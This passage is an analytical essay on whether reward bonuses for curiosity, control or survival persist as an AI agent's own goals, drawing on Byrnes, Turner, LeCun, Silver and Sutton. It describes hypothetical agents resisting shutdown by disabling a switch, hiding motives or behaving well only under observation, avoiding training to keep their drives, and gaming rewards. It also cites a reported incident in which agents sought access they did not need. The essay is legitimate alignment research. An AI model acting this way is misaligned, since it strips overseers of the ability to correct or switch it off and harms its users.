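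It is also unclear how much of this came from reinforcement learning. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to ask whether specific reinforcement learning runs strengthened the behaviour. Pretraining could have contributed too, since human writing is full of people who seek access, allies and information to get what they want. To separate the two, a developer could train one copy of a pretrained model with reinforcement learning on hard tasks, leave another copy without it, and compare how often each acquires access it doesn't need. Comparing two different products wouldn't settle the question, because they differ in many other ways.

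The incident did contain a rough version of the payoff test. Some agents believed that their own runs could no longer earn a pass, and others urged them to take part in risky experiments because they had nothing left to lose. Several did. This suggests that something besides their own score motivated them, although the group's success was still at stake and other agents were asking for help. It doesn't show that they valued knowledge or access for its own sake, because both still served the group.

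None of these results shows an agent valuing knowledge, power or survival as an end. Keys and Chests comes closest to showing an agent pursue a means after it stopped being useful, but habit explains that result, and collecting keys in a maze is very different from seeking power over people. Researchers could get stronger evidence by giving a language model a task, telling it truthfully that the task is complete and that nothing further will be scored, and leaving it an easy way to gain more access that would do its user some harm. A model that wanted access only as a means would not take it. If the model took it anyway, and found new ways to get access when the familiar one was closed, its behavior would be hard to explain unless it valued access as an end.

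## If drives are built in, do they stay as the agent's own ends?

The Keys and Chests agent got no reward for picking up keys, yet it went after spare ones it had no use for. A designer who adds a drive directly rewards a means to the goal, even when it no longer helps with the task. That should make the agent more likely to value the means for its own sake.

### Opening a cupboard that is plainly empty

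Suppose the kitchen robot gets a reward of 1 for each clean plate, and opening a cupboard takes a tenth as long as washing a plate, so opening one means giving up 0.1 in reward. A new cupboard has a 2% chance of containing something that saves the time it takes to wash 3 plates, so the expected gain from looking is 0.06. That is less than 0.1, so a robot with only the task reward leaves the cupboard shut. If the robot also gets a bonus of 0.2 for each new cupboard, the expected gain rises to 0.26 and it opens the door.

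Now suppose the cupboard has a glass door and the robot can see that it is empty. Opening it still earns 0.2, twice what the robot loses by opening it, so the robot opens it and leaves some dishes dirty to do so. By the test we used at the start, the robot is opening cupboards as an end. This is the best policy for the reward its designer gave it, so its training hasn't failed.

Steve Byrnes makes this argument about advanced AI in *The technical alignment problem*, an online chapter that he wrote in 2022 and revised in January 2026. He thinks a learning algorithm may need an innate curiosity drive to develop into a powerful AI, but he considers the drive dangerous because the AI may satisfy it at the expense of things people care about much more. In his example, an AI is so curious about patterns in the digits of π that it wipes out humanity and covers the Earth with supercomputers to calculate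 more digits.

Byrnes distinguishes two ways for an AI to end up with the wrong goals. *Outer misalignment* means that the reward favours something the designer didn't want. *Inner misalignment* means that the agent's value function wrongly estimates how much reward a plan will bring. The agent that collected spare keys had an inner problem, and a better learner would have stopped valuing the keys. A curiosity bonus creates an outer problem, which better learning doesn't fix, because even a perfect learner would correctly expect a reward of 0.2 from an empty cupboard.

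A drive for control or survival is more worrying. Byrnes compares a person who wants to live because life is wonderful with a sick old writer who refuses to die until his novel is done. For the writer, survival is an instrumental goal, so he has no reason to hold on once the book is finished. Byrnes thinks one could presumably build an AI that values survival for its own sake, but calls doing so a terrible idea.

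To see the difference, take the robot that does best to switch itself off because its kitchen will never get dirty again and each step costs 0.01 in electricity. If it also earns 0.05 per step for having control over its surroundings, then with a discount factor of 0.9 staying on is worth

$$\frac{0.05 - 0.01}{1 - 0.9} = 0.4$$

so it stays on. It also has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off, although it has no work left to do.

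### Fading the drive out

Removing the bonus once it is no longer needed doesn't change the trained network's weights. Without the bonus, the best policy is the one that is best for the task alone, and a robot following it would leave the glass cupboard shut. But as with the learned value of keys, the trained robot loses interest in cupboards only if it keeps training and opens enough of them to learn that they no longer bring any reward.

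In the closest experiment, Forbes and colleagues kept training agents on Montezuma's Revenge while the bonus shrank to zero. The agents' scores fell quickly. If the agents had come to value exploring for its own sake, they would presumably have kept exploring for a while, so the result suggests that their curiosity faded with the bonus. This is weak evidence, because an agent could lose points either by exploring less or by continuing to explore without purpose. These agents also didn't plan, and agents that do might behave differently.

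A more direct test would train two robots to the same skill level, one with a bonus that researchers later remove and the other from human demonstrations, without a bonus. Both would then work in a kitchen full of empty, glass-fronted cupboards. If the robot that once had the bonus opened more of them, its drive would have outlasted the bonus. Removing the bonus at different points in training would also show whether a later removal leaves more of the drive behind.

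Byrnes, who suggested switching off curiosity in a capable AI, thinks this would eventually even improve its abilities. He therefore considers curiosity a smaller problem than the parts of AI safety for which nobody has a plan. His main worry is that designers may switch it off too late. They might have to find the right moment by trial and error, and he has no great answer for how to do that safely with AIs that may be trying to deceive their testers.

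An AI might resist the change because it can foresee the result. If the robot values new cupboards and understands its training, it can predict that a few months without the bonus will end its interest in them, which is a loss by its present values. People interfere with their own rewards for a similar reason. *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025) gives the example of people with addictions who take medicines such as naltrexone. Byrnes describes this as editing their reward function to agree with what they want.

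Continued training might correct the robot, because its estimate falls whenever it opens a cupboard without getting a bonus. In the discussion under that essay, Byrnes agrees that an agent that never stops learning corrects most of its mistakes this way, except for irreversible actions and situations the agent deliberately avoids. So a robot could protect its interest in cupboards by not opening any until its trainers had finished. Byrnes's argument for this risk rests on reasoning rather than an experiment, and the risk arises only if the agent understands its own training well.

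The designer therefore has to remove the bonus after the agent can explore without it, but before the agent can prevent the change or hide its motives. There may be plenty of time between those two points. Experiments on small agents could help find this period, but the right reward depends on the agent's limits, so the right time for a small agent may be wrong for a larger one.

### Paying only for progress

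A designer can also keep the bonus but give it as the change in a score, which leaves the best policy unchanged if the score meets certain conditions. Lidayan and colleagues point out that a designer can convert almost any intrinsic reward to this form by using whatever it measures as the score. Information gain already has this form if the agent doesn't discount the future, with the agent's certainty as the score. If the robot knows that the tablets are in one of four cupboards, it has 2 bits of uncertainty, so it can earn 2 bits in total, whatever order it searches in. Once it knows where the tablets are, it gets no further bonus for looking for them.

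Curiosity about π doesn't run out in this way. Each new digit gives $\log_2 10$, about 3.3 bits, to an agent that can't predict it, and there are infinitely many digits. Lidayan and colleagues' guarantee for a trained policy requires a score with an upper limit, and this agent's score has none. The designer could cap the total bonus, but after reaching the cap the agent would get nothing for further digits.

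The guarantee covers the best policy, but a learner that sees only part of the sum can still go wrong. In the earlier example, opening a cupboard earned the robot 0.18 at once and cost it 0.02 on every later step, which cancelled out in the long run. Suppose the robot counts only the next three rewards and has no value function to estimate the rest. It values an empty cupboard at

$$0.18 - 0.9 \times 0.02 - 0.81 \times 0.02 \approx 0.15$$

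which is more than the 0.1 that opening it costs. The robot therefore opens it, although the best policy would not.

Lidayan and colleagues give a reason to accept the extra difficulty. As learning algorithms become more powerful, they may get better at finding behaviour that earns a large bonus at the expense of the task. A plain bonus that did no harm in a weak agent could therefore distort a stronger one's behaviour, but an agent that looks further ahead is less likely to make the robot's mistake above. Shaping doesn't repair a bad task reward, though, and the agent still has its usual reasons to seek information and survival as means to the task.

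### Selecting drives that serve the task

Evolution produced useful drives without a proof, and an engineer can likewise try many rewards and keep the one whose robots wash the most plates. These trials measure how well the policies that agents actually learn perform, which a theorem about the best policy doesn't cover. But they measure this only in the places where the engineer tests the robots.

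Suppose she tests her robots in flats with ten cupboards each. A bonus of 0.2 makes a robot open all ten. It loses one plate by doing this but saves five by finding the dishwasher tablets sooner, so she keeps the bonus. She then sends the robot to a block of flats with 2,000 unlocked cupboards, where it opens all of them and loses 200 plates.

She can then bring it back, lower the bonus and train again. Byrnes calls this cycle "the usual agent debugging loop" and gives the example of an agent that played the boat-racing game Coast Runners by going round in circles because this earned more points than racing. Designers can fix such an agent by changing its reward or its environment. Byrnes expects this to work well for some time and then fail badly, because an AI that plans well enough will treat the chance that someone switches it off or edits it as one more obstacle, just as a person packs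 a lunch if the cafeteria might be closed. It may then behave well while the engineer is watching, and the search will select it for doing so.

### Does a reward have to become a goal?

All this assumes that an agent comes to value what its reward favours, which Alexander Turner denies. The essay *Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)* accepts a narrower version of his claim, that a policy trained by current methods won't necessarily act to maximise its reward function. The robot might therefore get a bonus for new cupboards throughout training and never come to want them. This reply applies to the policy the robot learns, and the best policy for the reward would still open the empty cupboard.

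Turner's argument seems much weaker for drives than for the reward button, which the robot may never press during training. A curiosity bonus rewards the agent from the first hour, often thousands of times, for behaviour it already shows. If training can give an agent any goal, the behaviour that earns the bonus is a strong candidate for becoming one.

The essay also notes that some people do pursue reward. Researchers in the field are trying to build systems that maximise a reward function, subject to some constraints. If a curiosity bonus didn't improve a network's exploration, they would probably regard the method as a failure and change it until it did.

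Predicting exactly what the agent will want is harder. The robot's history of bonuses is consistent with a liking for new views, opening doors, learning, or the bonus itself, and these can lead to different behaviour in a new house. The same uncertainty affects drives that people add for safety. A commenter on *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes's introduction to the subject, points out that goal misgeneralisation remains a problem even when the reward is exactly the one you want. If you could write the motivation perfectly in code, it might be better to give it straight to the agent's planner and do without the reward.

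### Drives as a safety measure

Designers already use some drives as warnings, such as penalties for a robot that bends its joints too far or gets into situations it can't predict. Lidayan and colleagues explain that a penalty for surprise works well where unpredictable places are dangerous. Where everything is safe, it makes the agent stare at a wall instead of exploring.

In 2022, Yann LeCun proposed a design that keeps an agent's basic drives from drifting as it learns. The drives are built into an *intrinsic cost* module that measures how uncomfortable the agent's current situation is, and training never changes this module. A separate critic learns to predict future discomfort, and the agent plans its actions to keep that low.

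The critic does change, however, and the agent plans with its predictions. Suppose the fixed module registers a cost whenever someone cries out in pain. The critic may learn that hurting people leads to cost, or only that cries do. In the second case, the agent has a reason to keep people quiet. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes calls LeCun's analysis of these modules cursory and flawed, but credits him with having a proposal at all, which Byrnes says most researchers in the area don't.

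### Rewarding an agent for someone else's control

An agent could also have a drive to increase a person's empowerment instead of its own. Suppose a robot's owner can reliably bring about four outcomes in her kitchen, one of which is the robot being switched off. Her empowerment is $\log_2 4$, or 2 bits. If the robot disables its switch, she has three outcomes left and her empowerment falls to 1.58 bits. A robot rewarded for her empowerment therefore has a reason to leave the switch alone. It also doesn't have to guess what she wants.

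But empowerment counts outcomes whether or not anyone cares about them. If the robot installs four gadgets that she will never use, she can bring about eight outcomes, which is 3 bits. Now suppose she would switch the robot off before it finished. If it lets her, her empowerment stays at about 2 bits. If it disables the switch before installing the gadgets, she has seven outcomes, or 2.81 bits, so the robot disables the switch. With two people in the house, the robot also has to decide whose options count, because one person's control can reduce the other's.

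In 2025, Evan Ellis, Vivek Myers and colleagues tried a version of this idea on a language model that helps people write code. They trained the assistant to write the predictable stretches of a program and stop where the programmer needs to make a decision. In a study with 18 people, participants preferred it to a rival assistant 78% of the time. This is encouraging, but the assistant could only suggest text, which the programmer was free to ignore. We therefore learn little from the study about an agent that could get what it wants by bypassing the programmer.

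### Byrnes's field of reward function design

Byrnes thinks the choice of reward should be its own research field. If you train AlphaZero with −1 for winning and +1 for losing, it learns to lose, so a tiny change in the code produces a very different player. Yet he estimates that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning spends only a few paragraphs on what the reward should be. He sees the same neglect in neuroscience, where most researchers interested in AI study how the brain learns from rewards and hardly anyone studies the circuits that produce them.

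Byrnes wants researchers to study human social instincts in particular. Most people care about others and follow norms partly for their own sake, which he attributes to inborn drives. *Reward Function Design* (2025) calls these instincts apparent proof that some reward functions don't produce ruthless agents. The engineering question is then how the brain does this, and he has worked on it for years without reaching a firm answer.

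One of Byrnes's ideas is a reward that depends on what the agent is thinking as well as on what it does. A designer who can judge only behaviour can penalise only the lies she catches, and that penalty could teach the agent either to be honest or to avoid getting caught. A system that could read the agent's plans might tell the two apart. Curiosity bonuses already depend on the agent's internal state, since they often measure errors in its predictions, but Byrnes gives curiosity as an example of something that makes the safety problem worse.

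Human instincts are a mixed precedent for built-in drives. Byrnes warns that AIs might treat us as Europeans treated Native Americans, killing or enslaving people because that was more profitable than trading with them. But those Europeans had ordinary human social instincts. Such instincts produce kindness towards some people and not others, and Byrnes agrees that designers would have to think very carefully about whom an AI should have compassion for.

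### The dispute over "Era of Experience"

Byrnes mainly criticizes the adjustable reward that Silver and Sutton proposed in 2025, which combines signals such as the user's step count and changes with the user's feedback. He thinks a capable agent trained this way would cooperate only while cooperation served its interests.

He asks what behaviour would earn the most reward. If a wearable tracker counts the steps, the AI can earn more by taking the tracker and attaching it to a paint shaker. If the user's feedback is part of the reward, the AI can earn more by forcing the user to give good feedback.

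In a DeepMind podcast that Byrnes quotes, Silver said a system aiming to support human well-being would detect people's distress and change what it was optimising, though he didn't claim to have the answers. Byrnes objects that the AI could also reduce the signs of distress by changing the people.

Byrnes expects Silver and Sutton to reply that their user can keep correcting the reward. Suppose the user's feedback guides how the system chooses weights for 100 measured signals. Byrnes says a better way of choosing doesn't help if every possible set of weights leads to dangerous behaviour. The argument is strong if that premise is true. He supports it with examples and a challenge to write down a reward that he can't find a way to exploit, which is reasonable but not a proof. With today's weaker agents, correction should often work, because the owner of the shaken tracker can notice and change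 the reward.

Sutton answered Byrnes on the social network X in April 2025, and Byrnes replied. Sutton has also questioned the fear of AI in his talks. The Shanghai government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025) quotes him as saying that people and organisations who benefit from this fear stoke it. Rifat, in *What is the future of AI alignment?*, reports that Sutton argued in 2023 that it may one day be desirable, and even necessary, to grant advanced AI agents autonomy. On that view, an agent that keeps some ends of its own isn't necessarily a failure, so he and Byrnes disagree about what to aim for and about whether the reward would work.

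In *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path* (2026), Silver says that developing agents inside simulations will help because researchers can see how an agent behaves towards others, including lesser intelligences. Such tests could reveal an agent that mistreats weaker ones to satisfy its curiosity. They would reveal less about an agent that recognised the simulation and had a reason to behave well in it.

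According to The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing*, Silver and Sutton also suggest that agents in the real world could learn to recognise unintended consequences and adjust. But an agent can recognise that it has upset its owner without caring, and what it does next depends on what it values. They expect slow real-world processes, such as medical studies, to limit how fast things can go wrong, but this offers less protection against an agent that can do harm without waiting for a study.

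### Which drives can people correct?

One advantage of a designed drive is that anyone with access to the code can see it. Byrnes notes that programmers could in principle "turn the knobs" on an AI's social and moral drives, which we can't do with a person's, but warns that they might not understand what they were doing until it was too late. Nobody wrote a liking for keys into the Keys and Chests agent's code, so only testing could reveal it.

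But the knob changes the reward, not the trained network itself. Once the robot has learned to open cupboards, its interest in them is somewhere in its weights, whether it came from a bonus or from long practice. A designer who adds a bonus mainly gains a good idea of what to test for, and she can train a copy without the bonus for comparison.

However, a plain bonus makes it certain that the robot will come to value cupboards for their own sake. With only a task reward, it may or may not do so, and more training in kitchens with empty cupboards will tend to remove the habit. The same training strengthens the habit in a robot with the bonus, because the robot gets 0.2 for each empty cupboard.

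The possibility that a built-in drive will persist counts most heavily against giving an agent a drive for its own control or survival. A capable agent will probably seek both where they help with its task, so rewarding them separately has little benefit and gives the agent a reason to keep seeking them after the task is done. The case against curiosity is less clear because an agent may need it before it can work out what is worth knowing. A designer who adds it can cap the curiosity bonus, remove it while she can still correct the agent, and continue training in places where there is nothing useful to find.
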